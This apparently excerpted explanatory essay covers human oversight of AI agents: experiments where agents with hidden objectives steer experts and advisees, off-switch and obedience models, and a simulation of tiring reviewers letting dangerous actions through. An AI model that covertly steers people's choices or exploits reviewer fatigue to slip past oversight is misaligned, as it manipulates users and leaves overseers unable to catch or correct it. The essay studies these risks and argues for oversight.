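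If the 2024 pattern still holds, then as models improve, giving a human the final decision will reduce accuracy on more tasks. Even skilled people face a tradeoff when they check an agent's work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a company's data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more likely to leave parts of the test unfinished so that they could break the task down and examine the agent's output. The group was small, and having to think aloud may have made participants more careful than they would be at work.

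### When the expert adopts the agent's view

Many of the decisions people most want experts to keep making have no single right answer. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published for Anthropic by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin in October 2026, describes an experiment on such decisions. The researchers asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to use Claude Code to analyse data about an advisory service that a fictional farming cooperative had offered its members. Each specialist had to estimate how much the service had helped and recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it.

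The participants faced four choices, each with two defensible options. These included whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent, and whether to give large farms more weight than small ones (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). The participants did not know that a coin flip had decided which option each person's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

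Participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time; 50 per cent would have meant the agent had no influence. They switched sides 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with a position they had already taken. When they later justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

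A coin flip also set which final recommendation the agent favoured, but this had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). The agent's leanings on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, a manager who leaves the technical choices to an agent and keeps only the final decision may have little left to decide.

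Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and the experiment does not measure how often people catch an agent's errors. But it casts doubt on treating an expert's signature as a second opinion. Suppose two analysts work separately and each choose at random between the two options. They would agree on all four choices about 6 per cent of the time. If each instead follows an agent 86 per cent of the time, and the two agents have the same preferences, the analysts would agree on all four about 33 per cent of the time. This agreement would look like independent confirmation to the cooperative's board. Agents have such preferences even when none are assigned. In a check reported by KIberblick, an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs.

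The experiment probably overstates the everyday effect, because the agent had instructions to promote one side. The participants knew statistics but not farming, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 people had started. Greater experience did not reliably protect people, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). But with 50 participants, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

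Removing the agent might have left the farmers worse off. 凤凰网 reports severe flaws in 55 per cent of analyses done without AI and in 6 per cent of those done with it. Access to an agent was not randomized, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large. In 77 per cent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. A better remedy is an agent that asks for the participant's view first, or gives the best argument for each option.

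People may be no better at noticing an agent that works against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about money or personal problems. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted participants' preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial cases and 20 in the emotional ones, yet at least three-quarters of participants called them helpful. The participants were choosing for themselves, and someone paid to supervise an agent might be more suspicious, but a supervisor's satisfaction with an agent is still poor evidence that it is safe.

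### Giving way to another driver

*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) measured how one person's reliance on a machine affected someone else, which none of the experiments above did. It paired people whose choices cost each other money. Each of the 300 online participants drove a small robot car by remote control along a one-lane track, towards a partner's oncoming car. In each of ten rounds, a driver earned up to $1.50 for reaching the far end quickly. Leaving the road to let the partner pass cut the car's speed by 75 per cent.

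Game theorists call this situation the game of chicken. With invented payoffs, suppose a clear run is worth 10 to a driver and pulling over costs 4:

| Your choice | Your payoff if the other driver goes straight | Your payoff if the other driver pulls over |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0, because you crash | 10 |
| Pull over | 6 | 6 |

Drivers who take turns get 10 in one round and 6 in the next, an average of 8. But one of them has to give way first, without knowing whether the other will give way in return.

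Some of the cars had automatic braking, which stopped the car once before a collision and then let the driver decide what to do. Others had automatic steering, which swerved off the road at the last moment. Automatic steering raises the 0 in the table to about 6. Going straight is then never worse than pulling over, so two self-interested drivers both go straight, their cars swerve, and each driver gets about 6 instead of 8.

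The participants behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Half of the pairs could also send each other two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

| Car | One driver gave way (no messages) | Drivers took turns (no messages) | Drivers took turns (with messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

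People had time to be considerate when braking was automatic. Automatic steering removed their reason to be considerate, and the damage persisted after the researchers switched the steering off.

Automatic steering reduced crashes, which happened in 10.7 per cent of manual rounds without messages. Automatic braking had no detectable effect on them. Whether the lost courtesy outweighs the prevented crashes depends on how bad a crash is. With the invented payoffs, drivers who take turns do better than drivers with automatic steering unless the turn-takers crash in more than a quarter of rounds. If a crash loses each driver 100 instead of earning nothing, that limit falls to about 2 per cent. On a real road, where a crash can kill someone, automatic steering could easily be worth having.

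Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, found the same trade-off with another 240 people, half of them driving virtual cars. Automatic steering reduced collisions but also reciprocity.

Every version had a person at the controls, but that alone did not protect the other driver. That person still needed a reason to consider them. The researchers also tested cars with both automatic braking and automatic swerving, in which an automatic swerve took more time than pulling over voluntarily. When drivers could not exchange messages, those with both systems gave way about as often as those with automatic braking alone. A designer can therefore include an automatic backstop and preserve some courtesy by putting drivers who rely on it at a slight disadvantage. The experiment involved strangers playing for small sums,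 with no pedestrians or passengers, so we can infer little from it about how large the effect would be in traffic.

### When an uncertain agent should ask

A machine can also leave a decision to a person instead of taking it away, as automatic steering did. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is meant to serve a human but is unsure how much the human will value an action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

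A perfectly rational human allows every action that would help and stops every action that would harm. A robot that waits for this human's decision therefore keeps all the gains and avoids all the losses. If waiting has no downside of its own, it is never worse than acting at once, and it is better whenever the action might be harmful. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by asking.

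Real people make mistakes. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, and deferring to a perfect human yields 9. Now suppose the person errs at rate e, so that they wrongly refuse a share e of good actions and wrongly allow a share e of bad ones. Deferring then yields

**0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e**

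This falls below 7 once e exceeds about 18 per cent.

| Chance that the action is bad | Acting at once | Deferring | Deferring is worse if the person errs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |

In the second row the agent is more reliable, and the person has to be about nine times as accurate to be worth asking. Good actions outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so even a few wrong refusals outweigh the rare disaster the person prevents. The research on vigilance suggests that people would instead pay less attention as the agent became more reliable.

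Two reviewers with the same overall error rate can differ in how often they allow dangerous actions and how often they refuse good ones. Anthropic's testers allowed 86 per cent of the dangerous commands they saw. A reviewer with that record could still improve on the agent in the first row if they refused fewer than about 3 per cent of good actions. In the second row, the limit would be about 0.3 per cent. In this model, a reviewer who approves nearly everything does little harm and little good, but the model leaves out the time everyone spends waiting.

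The 18 per cent limit also depends on adding everyone's gains and losses together. Suppose the agent's user gets the +10 and a bystander suffers the −20. The bystander loses 2 units on average if the agent acts at once, and 2e if it defers. As long as wrong refusals harm only the user, the bystander is better off with any reviewer who stops at least some bad actions.

The original off-switch model relied on convenient assumptions about the robot's beliefs and human irrationality that typically do not hold. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any set of robot beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that five statistics determine the robot's best choice. Using this result still requires estimating how often, and in what way, people go wrong.

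The human in the basic game also knows which actions are good. If every proposal instead looks the same on the approval screen, the reviewer can only allow them all, for an average payoff of 7, or refuse them all, for a payoff of 0. Asking the reviewer then adds nothing, however rational the reviewer is. A developer asked to approve a script without seeing it is in nearly the same position.

### A confident agent with the wrong goal

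The discussion so far has assumed that the agent correctly estimates its own reliability. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines what happens when it does not. The paper first shows that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that works out what they really want can do better than one that obeys literally. For example, a patient might forget taking a dose of medicine and ask a care robot for another. A robot that understands the patient's interest in staying healthy should not simply hand it over.

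This advantage depends on the robot having the right model of what people care about. If the model leaves out a concern, the robot may treat an order to stop as a mistake when the person gave it because of that missing concern. More evidence may not help, because the robot interprets all of it through the same faulty model. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should sometimes disobey orders but err on the side of obedience.

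In the earlier example, suppose the agent estimates that 1 per cent of its actions are bad, and the person errs 10 per cent of the time. If the estimate is right, deferring to the person lowers the average result by 0.81 units per action. But if the agent has misunderstood the goal and half of its actions are bad, acting at once yields −5 units on average and deferring yields 3.5, which is 8.5 units better. Deferring is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a 9 per cent chance that the agent has the goal wrong.

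A confidently mistaken agent will put that chance close to zero and conclude that it doesn't need to ask. Someone else has to decide in advance that it should defer, which is an argument for making deference a rule instead of leaving the agent to calculate case by case whether to defer.

The argument also holds only if the person can recognise the mistake. Suppose the reviewer approves nine in ten of the agent's proposals, whether good or bad. Deferring to this reviewer saves only 0.5 units if the agent has the goal wrong and loses 0.97 if the agent has it right. Deferring is then worthwhile only if the chance that the agent is wrong exceeds about two in three. The specialists in the farming experiment may have been more like this reviewer than like an independent judge, at least on choices where neither option was clearly wrong.

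Anthropic supports human oversight for a related reason, that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which covers its general-access Claude models, Anthropic says the models should generally put safety first when aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is a good one even if people are no more accurate than the model on a typical action, as long as they can correct a flaw that the model's own reasoning would not reveal.

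Not undermining oversight also demands less of a model than asking permission does. A model can run thousands of harmless commands without approval and still let people stop or retrain it. The low error limits in the table are therefore a reason not to require routine approval of a reliable agent's actions, but they do little to weaken the case for a working off switch.

### How much to send to a tiring reviewer

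In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) explored how many of an agent's actions people should review, using a simulation in which reviewers tire. No people took part, and Turan assumed how quickly attention fades.

The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, deliberately weighted towards hard cases. Turan labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or a block. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score, sends those above a chosen threshold to the reviewer and lets the others run.

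A fresh reviewer in the model catches every dangerous action. After a set number of reviews, called the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 per cent.

| Reviews before tiring | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
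|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer had a capacity of 25, about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions got through if the guard sent every action for review, and about 35 got through if it sent 64 per cent. The guard missed some dangerous actions when it sent fewer, but the reviewer caught enough of the others to make up for it.

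Each review uses attention that the reviewer may need for a later action. Suppose the reviewer has begun to tire and 20 dangerous actions are still to come. If one extra review now lowers the chance of catching each of them by two percentage points, the reviewer will catch 0.4 fewer of them on average. Even if the reviewer were certain to catch a dangerous action in the extra review, that review would be worth doing only if the action had more than about a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous. By contrast, when Turan left fatigue out and counted an allowed action that should have been blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy by that measure was to send the reviewer almost everything.

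Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue. The model also gives the reviewer no breaks and assumes they start out perfect, unlike Anthropic's testers, who missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. If a reviewer starts out poor and declines slowly, each extra review lowers their accuracy less but is also less useful.

For real companies, the best share could be much smaller than 64 per cent, because two-thirds of the simulated actions were dangerous, whereas nearly all of a coding agent's ordinary commands are harmless. The figure also depends on labels that reflect one person's judgement. When Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one rated 45 of the actions safe and the pragmatic one 87.

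Although the curve is invented, reviewers do face real pressure. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list overloaded oversight as one way such systems can fail.

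A company can respond by sending reviewers fewer actions or by giving them more capacity, for example through shorter shifts. In the simulation, 57 per cent of dangerous actions got through when a reviewer with a capacity of 25 was sent every action, and 42 per cent when the reviewer was sent the share that worked best. Doubling the capacity while still sending every action cut the figure to 39 per cent, and doing both cut it to 22 per cent.
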